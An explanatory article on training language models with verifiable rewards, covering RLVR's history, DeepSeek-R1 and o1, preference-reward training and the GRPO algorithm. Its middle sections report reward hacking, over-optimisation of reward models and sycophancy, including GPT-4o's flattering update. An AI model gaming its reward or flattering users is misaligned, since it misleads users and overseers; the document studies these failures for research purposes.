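# Reasoning models and coding agents trained with verifiable rewards

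## What reinforcement learning on checked results is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Developers first used it on mathematics and competition programming, where it produced "reasoning models" that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They then extended it to coding agents, which edit files and run commands until they finish a software task.

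### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining sets the network's parameters by training it to predict the next token across a large body of existing text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, reports that V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model given a question may continue the text without answering it, so developers add supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to give those responses a higher probability.

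This kind of fine-tuning needs people to write or select the responses, and the model learns to imitate whatever those responses contain. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human solutions often leave out the checking and reflection that a learner would need to see. Imitation has a further weakness with code, because a program can closely resemble a correct one and still not work. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one extra space, which can stop a Python program from running.

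Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at a task, so it needs no examples to copy. The model is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token given everything before it. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

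On a hard problem, most of the rollout is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Prompting alone can produce some of this reasoning, for example by asking the model to "think step by step", a technique that the software developer Simon Willison recalls as dating from a May 2022 paper (Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Reinforcement learning goes further, since rewarding correct answers also reinforces whatever kinds of reasoning tend to come before them.

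### The checker

Write x for a task and y for the model's output. A verifiable reward is a function V(x, y), computed by a program, that returns 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it does not. Training looks for parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[V(x, y)],

the average over tasks x in the training set and over the outputs y that the policy produces for them. Since V takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Working systems adjust the formula a little. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave 10 points for a correct answer instead of 1, and subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point.

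Suppose the task is to add up the integers from 1 to 100. The task comes with a stored answer, 5050, and the prompt instructs the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The checker extracts that number and compares it with the stored one. The score ignores the working, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a correct derivation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper, warns about this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Every token in a successful attempt gets credit, including those in dead ends, and he thinks it is a delusion to infer from such a reward that the model has learned a sound process.

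For code, the checker runs the output against tests. For example, the tests for a function `is_leap_year(year)` might expect True for 2024 and 2000, and False for 2023 and 1900. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes three of these tests but fails on 1900, so V = 0. Without the 1900 test, V would be 1 for the same faulty function. V measures only agreement with the tests, which cover only some of the possible inputs.

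Kambhampati points out that a 1-or-0 reward also provides no learning signal if a model makes, say, 15 guesses at a problem and all are wrong. The method therefore depends on starting with a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Training R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, took 10,400 steps of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. At that scale, grading each attempt has to take almost no time or compute.

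Some problems are inherently easy to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to verify. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, observes that the same holds for many differential equations, since a solution can be checked by substituting it back into the equation. Other problems become easy to check through work done beforehand. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, takes about as much work as adding them unless there is an answer key. Jason Wei, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, gives the examples of a competition problem with an answer key and a coding problem with test cases of ample coverage (Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*). Someone has to write the key or tests only once, and they can then be used to check every later attempt.

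Much valuable work has no such checker. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and readers may still disagree about whether the essay is good. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. DeepSeek's researchers said they could not easily build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, they relied on human-annotated examples and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

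Even when a checker exists, it can be too slow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, lists three conditions for practice at a task: it must be possible to start a fresh attempt, it must be practical to make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to score each one. Software engineering in early 2025 met the first and third conditions better than the second. DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it extensively because the evaluations took so long, and R1 showed no great improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks.

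Wei generalizes this pattern into a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to grade, as Wei acknowledges, so success on them is weak evidence about work that a program can only partly check. In one of his own examples, a layperson can quickly see whether a site like Instagram loads and posts photographs, but not whether it is secure or could handle a surge of traffic.

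### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Rewarding programs for what they do when run is older than the name RLVR. Le and colleagues cite reinforcement learning systems from 2017 and 2018 that wrote programs in small, special-purpose languages. In 2022 a system called CompCoder rewarded code that compiled, as *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) recounts, and CodeRL, from Salesforce Research, moved on to unit tests for general Python problems. CodeRL used four scores:

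| Result of running the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when the tests run | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes all tests | +1.0 |

A second network, the critic, learned to predict these results, which let training give different tokens of a program different amounts of credit. The model had 770 million parameters. On APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems split evenly between training and testing, it solved 2.69% of the test problems in one attempt and 20.98% within a thousand attempts. Both results were records at the time, ahead of much larger models. A 2024 method, RLEF, included execution feedback within each attempt. The model received the results of running its code and could revise it over several turns, and training optimised the correctness of the final version. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*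 (2026) places RLEF in this line of work.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024 brought reinforcement learning on long chains of thought to wide attention. Two months later, Lambert and colleagues introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). They took the standard objective for preference training, which scores outputs with a reward model, a network trained to predict what people would prefer, and replaced that network with a verification function. Their roughly 30,000 prompts came from school-level word problems, harder competition mathematics, and instructions with a constraint that a program could test. They left code execution for later work. They presented RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods, including RLEF, so their contribution was mainly to name the technique and use it in training a general-purpose model. The gains were concentrated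 in the kinds of tasks used for training. In their largest model, the score on the MATH benchmark rose from 59.9 to 67.3 during this stage, while the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the RLVR training mix, fell from 97.2 to 95.9.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper described a training method at much larger scale. To make R1-Zero, the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded a pretrained model only for correct results and the required format. They avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high score without doing what the task intended. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was difficult to read. Training for R1, the more polished model, began with thousands of curated examples, alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and added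 preference-based rewards for the last 400 steps.

*Nature* published the work on 17 September 2025 after peer review. It is still unclear how much of the model's reasoning came from reinforcement learning alone, because DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose, but the base model may have picked up some reasoning habits from it.

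### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's documents support a weaker statement than later writers often make when they describe o1 as the first big success of RLVR. The launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), attributes the model's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that works on its chain of thought. It reports that performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking per question. It also gives reasons for showing users only a summary of the reasoning, including competitive advantage. The December 2024 system card (OpenAI, 2024) adds broad categories of data (public, licensed from partners, made in-house) and briefly mentions an "RLHF alignment step", meaning some preference training.

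*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) reports that OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code in a secure environment, so that it could test and revise a solution within a single attempt. The earlier o1-preview had not been trained to run code. The paper calls programming contests "objectively gradable", but its main text, like the other two documents, does not say what earned a reward in training, what did the checking, or whether intermediate steps received scores. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, says that the process rewarded desired reasoning steps. OpenAI's documents do not say this, and the same article notes that OpenAI had not disclosed details of the training.

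It is still reasonable to infer that o1 learned largely from checked answers. Its gains were greatest in mathematics and code, and human raters did not prefer o1-preview to its predecessor GPT-4o on some natural language tasks, as one would expect from such training. But OpenAI also used a "learned scoring function" to choose among o1's finished solutions, so it had neural graders and may have used them in training too.

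### From one answer to an agent

In the training described so far, a model receives a prompt, writes one output and stops. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat this as a single-step decision problem in which the prompt is the whole state of the world, the output is the only action, and the reward follows immediately. This structure is the same whether the reward comes from a checker or from a model of human preferences.

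An agent acts many times. At step t the world is in some state s_t, for instance all the files in a code repository. The model receives an observation o_t, which usually shows only part of that state, and produces an action a_t. The action may change the state to s_{t+1}, a new observation comes back, and the cycle repeats. Training now maximises the expected value of the sum

Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t),

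where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the plainest case every term is zero except the last, which is the checker's verdict on the finished work.

An agent might have to fix the faulty leap-year function inside a calendar program. It runs the test suite and sees that the test for 1900 fails. It then opens the file, finds the rule about divisibility by 4, edits it and runs the tests again. A program called a harness passes each command to a sandbox, an isolated container, and returns the output. The rollout now contains all these commands and results as well as the model's reasoning. *Agent-R1* (2025) therefore organises training around rounds of observation, action and response, whereas earlier methods worked token by token.

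Released models also gained tool use within months. At launch, o1-preview did not offer developers tool use. DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools either, though its developers thought a training environment for tool use would not be hard to build. OpenAI's February 2025 paper describes an early o3 that often wrote a slow brute-force program and compared its outputs with those of a faster one, a habit that emerged in training without engineers designing it. By April 2025, the released o3 and o4-mini could search the web and run Python in the middle of a chain of thought, according to their system card (OpenAI, 2025).

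In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of language model training and said it had taken up computing power originally meant for pretraining. Research on agents has since adopted the same framework. The survey by Zhang and colleagues draws on more than five hundred works, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, uses the reinforcement learning loop to describe agents in general. RLVR is thus a standard part of training in late 2026, though its exact share in the newest commercial models is harder to establish, for the same reason as with o1.

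## How a checked reward differs from a learned preference reward

Before RLVR, reinforcement learning for language models mostly meant preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its reward comes from a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. The two methods differ in what the reward measures and in what happens when a model trains on it for a long time.

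### Preference training step by step

Developers start from a model that they have already fine-tuned on example responses. For each prompt x, the model writes two responses and a rater picks the better one. Call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. The developers then fit a reward model r, a network with parameters φ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties a rater's choice to the difference between two scores:

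P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the rater's actual choice, averaged over all pairs:

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Minimising the loss raises the scores of winners and lowers those of losers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt would therefore change nothing, so a reward model has no natural pass mark. A score of 3.2 means only that a response ranks above one with a score of 2.9.

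In the last step, the reward model stays fixed and the policy π_θ trains against it, maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_0).

Here π_0 is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_0(y | x)) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy drifts away. The constant β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. According to Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the usual procedure keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected reward.

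Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For any reward r, the optimal policy under the objective above is proportional to π_0(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Developers can put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on a fixed set of pairs.

### Five points of difference

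| | Learned preference reward | Checked reward |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the score | The response as it reads | The result, such as a final answer or a program's behaviour under test |
| Source of the judgement | Raters who compare pairs, and a network that generalises from them | Whoever wrote the answer key or the tests |
| Cost per score | A pass through a large network, after the expense of collecting comparisons | A run of a program |
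| Long optimisation | The score can keep rising while quality falls | The score stays tied to the check, including any gaps in it |
| Tasks covered | Anything that raters can compare | Only tasks with a checkable result |

The preferences in "human feedback" can also come from a model. *DeepSeek-R1*'s helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the better one. The researchers collected four judgments on each pair, randomised the order of the responses, and kept only pairs with a clear gap between the two. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers.

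A checker can compare two numbers instantly, but running code takes longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a checker's score as instant and nearly free, which is true of the first case. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that the rule-based checks tended to be time-consuming, so the engineers hid the delay by running them alongside other parts of the training.

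The two rewards also make learning hard in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, identifies the main difficulty of preference training as estimating a hidden quality from the noisy judgments of raters who disagree. A checker's score has little noise, but successes may be so rare that the policy rarely finds one. A reward model can rank attempts even when all of them have failed, which can help training if the ranking reflects real progress.

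### Over-optimisation of a reward model

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs with high scores, and some of these score highly because the reward model misjudges them. Past a certain point, training raises the score but lowers the quality it is supposed to track. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking and an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

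Measuring the effect with people would take a very large number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore put a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in the place of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first, reached a peak and fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

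R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a describes the early gains and b the rate at which they erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had about the same a and a smaller b, so policies trained against them could go further before the decline set in. More comparisons helped too, though proxies with fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would still increase with the proxy's, but more slowly. The decline in the gold score therefore suggests that the proxy's errors have some structure, which a policy can learn to exploit. Response length is the most familiar example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) names exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

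The drift penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Removing the reward model does not help much either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation. The main weakness of the 2022 study is that its gold standard was also a neural network, so it did not measure people's actual opinions.

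### Sycophancy

The best-known problem with optimising for preferences is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. If a user writes that 1900 was surely a leap year, one response might agree, and another might explain that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Some raters will favour the response that agrees because it feels supportive or because they share the mistake.

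A small bias of this kind can grow during training. Suppose the starting model gives each response half the time, and the reward model scores the agreeable one higher by 1. Under the formula for the best policy, the odds of agreement become e^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the model agrees 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred the agreeable response. With β = 0.25, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it agrees 98% of the time.

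Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result and then test how often reward models score agreement above correction. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses each and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Optimising for preference by selecting the best-scored of N responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest.

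In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it did not publish an experiment that isolates the cause. Its tests before the launch had looked good, partly because the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

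A checker with the right answer key gives the leap-year mistake a zero, however pleasantly the response is worded. If it rewarded the mistake, the key would be wrong and someone could correct it. With a preference reward, there may be no error to correct, because if raters prefer agreement, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will also give agreement higher scores.

### Short ratings and long tasks

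In the earlier example of an agent repairing a faulty calendar program, two runs might each end with a message saying the bug is gone. A rater who reads only the messages will choose the clearer one. To find out which repair works, the rater has to run the code, as a test suite does. Rating the steps along the way is no easier, because whether it was wise to open one file before another depends on what happens later.

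When people compare two failed runs, they still pick a winner. The reward model has no pass mark, so its scores can lead the policy towards failures that read better. A final test gives both runs a zero, so the policy can raise its average only by completing the task more often. People could in principle compare finished runs instead of messages, but each comparison might take hours and would yield one preference.

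Reward models also tend to be trained on data very unlike a long task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that they are especially open to hacking when outputs differ from their training data. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens and on questions that did not require reasoning. During R1's training, that model scored only the final summary that users read, because the researchers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. OpenAI kept user preferences away from o1's chain of thought because it wanted the reasoning to remain a faithful record that it could monitor. In both cases, any preference reward could affect the reasoning only indirectly.

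Ratings from real users have a similar limit. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A thumbs-up records how a reply seemed when it arrived, before the user has seen the consequences of following its advice or using its code.

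### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1 is the most detailed public case of a large model trained with both kinds of reward, because DeepSeek tested it after each stage of training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school math competition, and the Codeforces rating measures skill in programming contests. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.0 contain open-ended requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's responses with those of another model.

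| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then rule-based rewards | 77.9 | 1444 | 53.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model, then fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 77.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 1687 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
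| R1 | Dev3, then rule-based and preference rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement learning on checked reasoning tasks raised the AIME score by 15 points, or four to five problems. It had little consistent effect on the preference benchmarks, with ArenaHard falling by 3.8 points and AlpacaEval rising by 5.7. In the last stage, from Dev3 to R1, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME changed by only 1.7 points, about half a problem.

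That last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one such case in the *Nature* supplement, the reward rose over about 700 steps with the helpfulness model while the share of Codeforces problems that the policy solved on its first attempt fell. The share stayed between 0.28 and 0.36, so the loss was at most eight percentage points. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern, but they measured quality with a gold reward model instead of working programs.

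By contrast, 10,400 steps of training on rule-based rewards raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to preference training, because AIME tests what R1-Zero's reward measured, while the helpfulness model was never trained to judge contest programs.

Several other things changed between the stages, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the reward. DeepSeek trained Dev3 from the base model rather than from Dev2, fine-tuning it on new data. This data included about 600,000 reasoning samples that DeepSeek had generated with the checkpoint from the first reinforcement learning stage and filtered for correctness. The final stage used rule-based rewards throughout and added learned preference rewards only for its last 400 steps, which may be why the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points. The ArenaHard result has a separate problem. DeepSeek-V3 had judged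 the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 had in effect been trained for a similar test.

In OpenAI's evaluation of o1-preview, human trainers compared anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts and voted for the one they preferred. They chose o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. People evidently value the gains from reasoning training where correctness matters. However, OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how it trained the two models to attribute this pattern to checked rewards.

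### A controlled comparison

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, removed most of these confounds. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and the reward. They trained one copy on mathematics with a checker, and another on open-ended chat with a reward model and no reference answers.

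The models trained with the checker and with the reward model scored almost the same on MATH500, a set of competition problems, at 79.8 and 79.2, up from 71.6 before training. Their scores were also close on a programming benchmark, at 82.9 and 82.3. The model trained with the checker did slightly better on the harder AIME problems, scoring 14.3 to the other's 11.7. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, however, it scored only 29.9, while the model trained on chat scored 61.2. Using the reward model instead of the checker on the mathematics prompts changed the mathematics and chat scores little, so the gain in chat depended on open-ended prompts as well as a learned reward.

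These results count against the simple reading of DeepSeek's table, that checked rewards improve reasoning while reward models improve only the manner of the replies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correctness. But their runs had only 60 rounds of about a thousand responses, compared with some 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training, so over-optimisation had little time to appear. The study also used only single-turn replies of at most 3,072 tokens, so it doesn't show which reward works better for long agentic tasks.

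### Training on both rewards

Reasoning models and chat models overlap in how they are rewarded. R1, a reasoning model, received both kinds of reward. OpenAI says the things it rewards when updating GPT-4o, a chat model, include correct answers, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. Wang and colleagues show that both kinds of training fit the same equation. Each adjusts the probability of a token by some coefficient, and the reward in that coefficient can come from a checker or a reward model.

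The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to choose between them by type of prompt, as DeepSeek did, with checkers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. The order of training matters too. When Yin and colleagues used the checker first and the reward model second, their 4-billion-parameter model got its best MATH500 score, 83.2, and strong results on ArenaHard. Its AlpacaEval score was 48.8, well below the 61.2 from chat training alone.

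Combining a checked reward with a learned one for the same output is harder, because in a weighted sum a wrong answer with polished reasoning can outscore a correct one with clumsy reasoning. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by ranking attempts instead of adding their scores. It builds on DeepSeek-R1's algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. G3PO ranks every correct attempt above every incorrect one, then orders the attempts within each of those two sets by a learned score for the quality of their reasoning steps. The ranks become evenly spaced values from +2 to −2, which set the direction and strength of the update. If three of six attempts are correct, the highest-ranked wrong attempt gets −0.4, whereas ranking by the learned score alone could have given it +2.

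Applied to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, G3PO averaged 42.1% over seven benchmarks. Training with the checker alone gave 37.4%, the learned score alone 37.1%, and the best weighted sum of the two 39.5%. The researchers also trained for three times the usual period to see whether the policy would exploit the learned score. With a plain sum of the two rewards, the average learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and responses more than doubled in length, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. G3PO showed milder inflation, and its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%.

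The mathematics results come from a single training run per method, and Pronesti and colleagues did not test larger models. G3PO also depends heavily on the checker. If the checker wrongly passes a solution, G3PO ranks it above every solution that failed, however good their reasoning. With a weighted sum, the learned score could offset part of the error.

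## How pass and fail results become a model update

A checker returns one number for a rollout that may contain thousands of tokens, and training has to use that number to update a model with billions of parameters. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, computes the update by comparing the scores of several rollouts of the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using a learned reward model to score rollouts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept GRPO but replaced the learned reward model with rule-based checks.

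### From a score to a gradient

A neural network learns by moving its parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises some quantity fastest. A test suite has no gradient, because it only reports a pass or a fail. The policy does have one, since the probability it assigns to an output varies smoothly with its parameters θ. For a task x, the average reward is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · V(x, y) over all possible outputs y, and its gradient equals

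E[V(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)].

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the average is taken over the policy's own outputs. Training can therefore estimate this average by sampling rollouts from the policy, scoring them, and averaging their ∇ log π_θ terms, each weighted by its rollout's score. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token contributes to the gradient.

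Without a baseline, rollouts with a reward of 0 would contribute nothing to the gradient estimate, and the estimate would be noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on the task, from each rollout's reward. The difference is the advantage, which is positive for a rollout that scored above the baseline and negative for one that scored below it. A good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It also leaves the average gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the particular rollout, because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1.

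### One GRPO update

For each task, a frozen copy of the current policy, π_old, writes a group of G rollouts y_1, …, y_G. The checker gives them scores r_1, …, r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

The group's mean serves as the baseline. The standard deviation, std(r), measures how much the scores vary.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25. If 7 of the 8 had passed, the single failure would get −2.65 and each pass +0.38. The rarer result in a group always gets an advantage of larger magnitude per attempt.

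GRPO applies A_i to every token the model wrote in rollout i, dead ends included. The policy then maximises the average over tasks of

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_{i,t} ],

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in rollout i and t counts through them. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability that the current policy gives to token t, divided by the probability that π_old gave it. It starts at 1. Since rollouts are expensive, developers often make several updates from one batch, and the ratio corrects for the growing gap between the policy in training and the policy that wrote the text.

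Clipping limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.30 stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 0.36 in a passing rollout or falls below 0.24 in a failing one. Taking the minimum means the limit applies only to movement in the intended direction. If other updates have moved the probability the wrong way, the correction is not clipped.

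The last term is the drift penalty from preference training, again with strength β but estimated token by token. The penalty is D = q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under a reference model, usually the starting model, divided by its probability under the current policy.

Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 512 outputs, 16 for each of 32 questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the engineers generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the policy had already changed 15 times since generating the outputs. Outputs could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could end up far from the original model.

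DeepSeek also clipped loosely, at least in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, where it set ε to 10. By the formula, a token then stops contributing to the gradient only when its ratio exceeds 11, and the lower limit of −9 never applies because the ratio is always positive. DeepSeek found that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher ε risked making training unstable.

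### PPO's second network

GRPO takes its clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that developers had widely used for preference training. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which reads an unfinished rollout and predicts the reward still to come. Write v(s_t) for its prediction at step t. PPO computes

δ_t = r_t + γ v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t),

and sets the advantage at step t to δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, a step that lifts the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7 gets an advantage of +0.4. Different parts of one rollout can thus get different amounts of credit.

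*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train when only the last token gets a reward, because it has to make accurate predictions at every earlier token. GRPO replaces these predictions with the average reward across rollouts of the same task. But it needs several rollouts of every task and doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout.

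### When a group has nothing to teach

If all the rollouts in a group get the same score, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group adds nothing to the update, apart from any drift penalty, though its rollouts took as much compute as any others.

Let p be the chance that one attempt passes, and treat the attempts as independent. All G pass with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group, with at least one pass and one failure, is therefore

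1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one attempt passes | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time. A larger group is more likely to be useful, but a fixed number of rollouts makes fewer large groups. At p = 1%, 512 rollouts yield on average 4.8 useful groups if split into 32 groups of 16, and 4.4 if split into 16 groups of 32. Developers gain more from changing p, which they can do by choosing other tasks or improving the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

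### Choosing tasks and warming up the policy

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a widely cited set of changes to GRPO. One of them, dynamic sampling, discards every group whose attempts all received the same score and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on tasks of middling difficulty. With a 1% pass rate and 16 attempts per group, dynamic sampling discards 85% of the groups, including many from problems at the edge of the model's ability. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of attempts per prompt.

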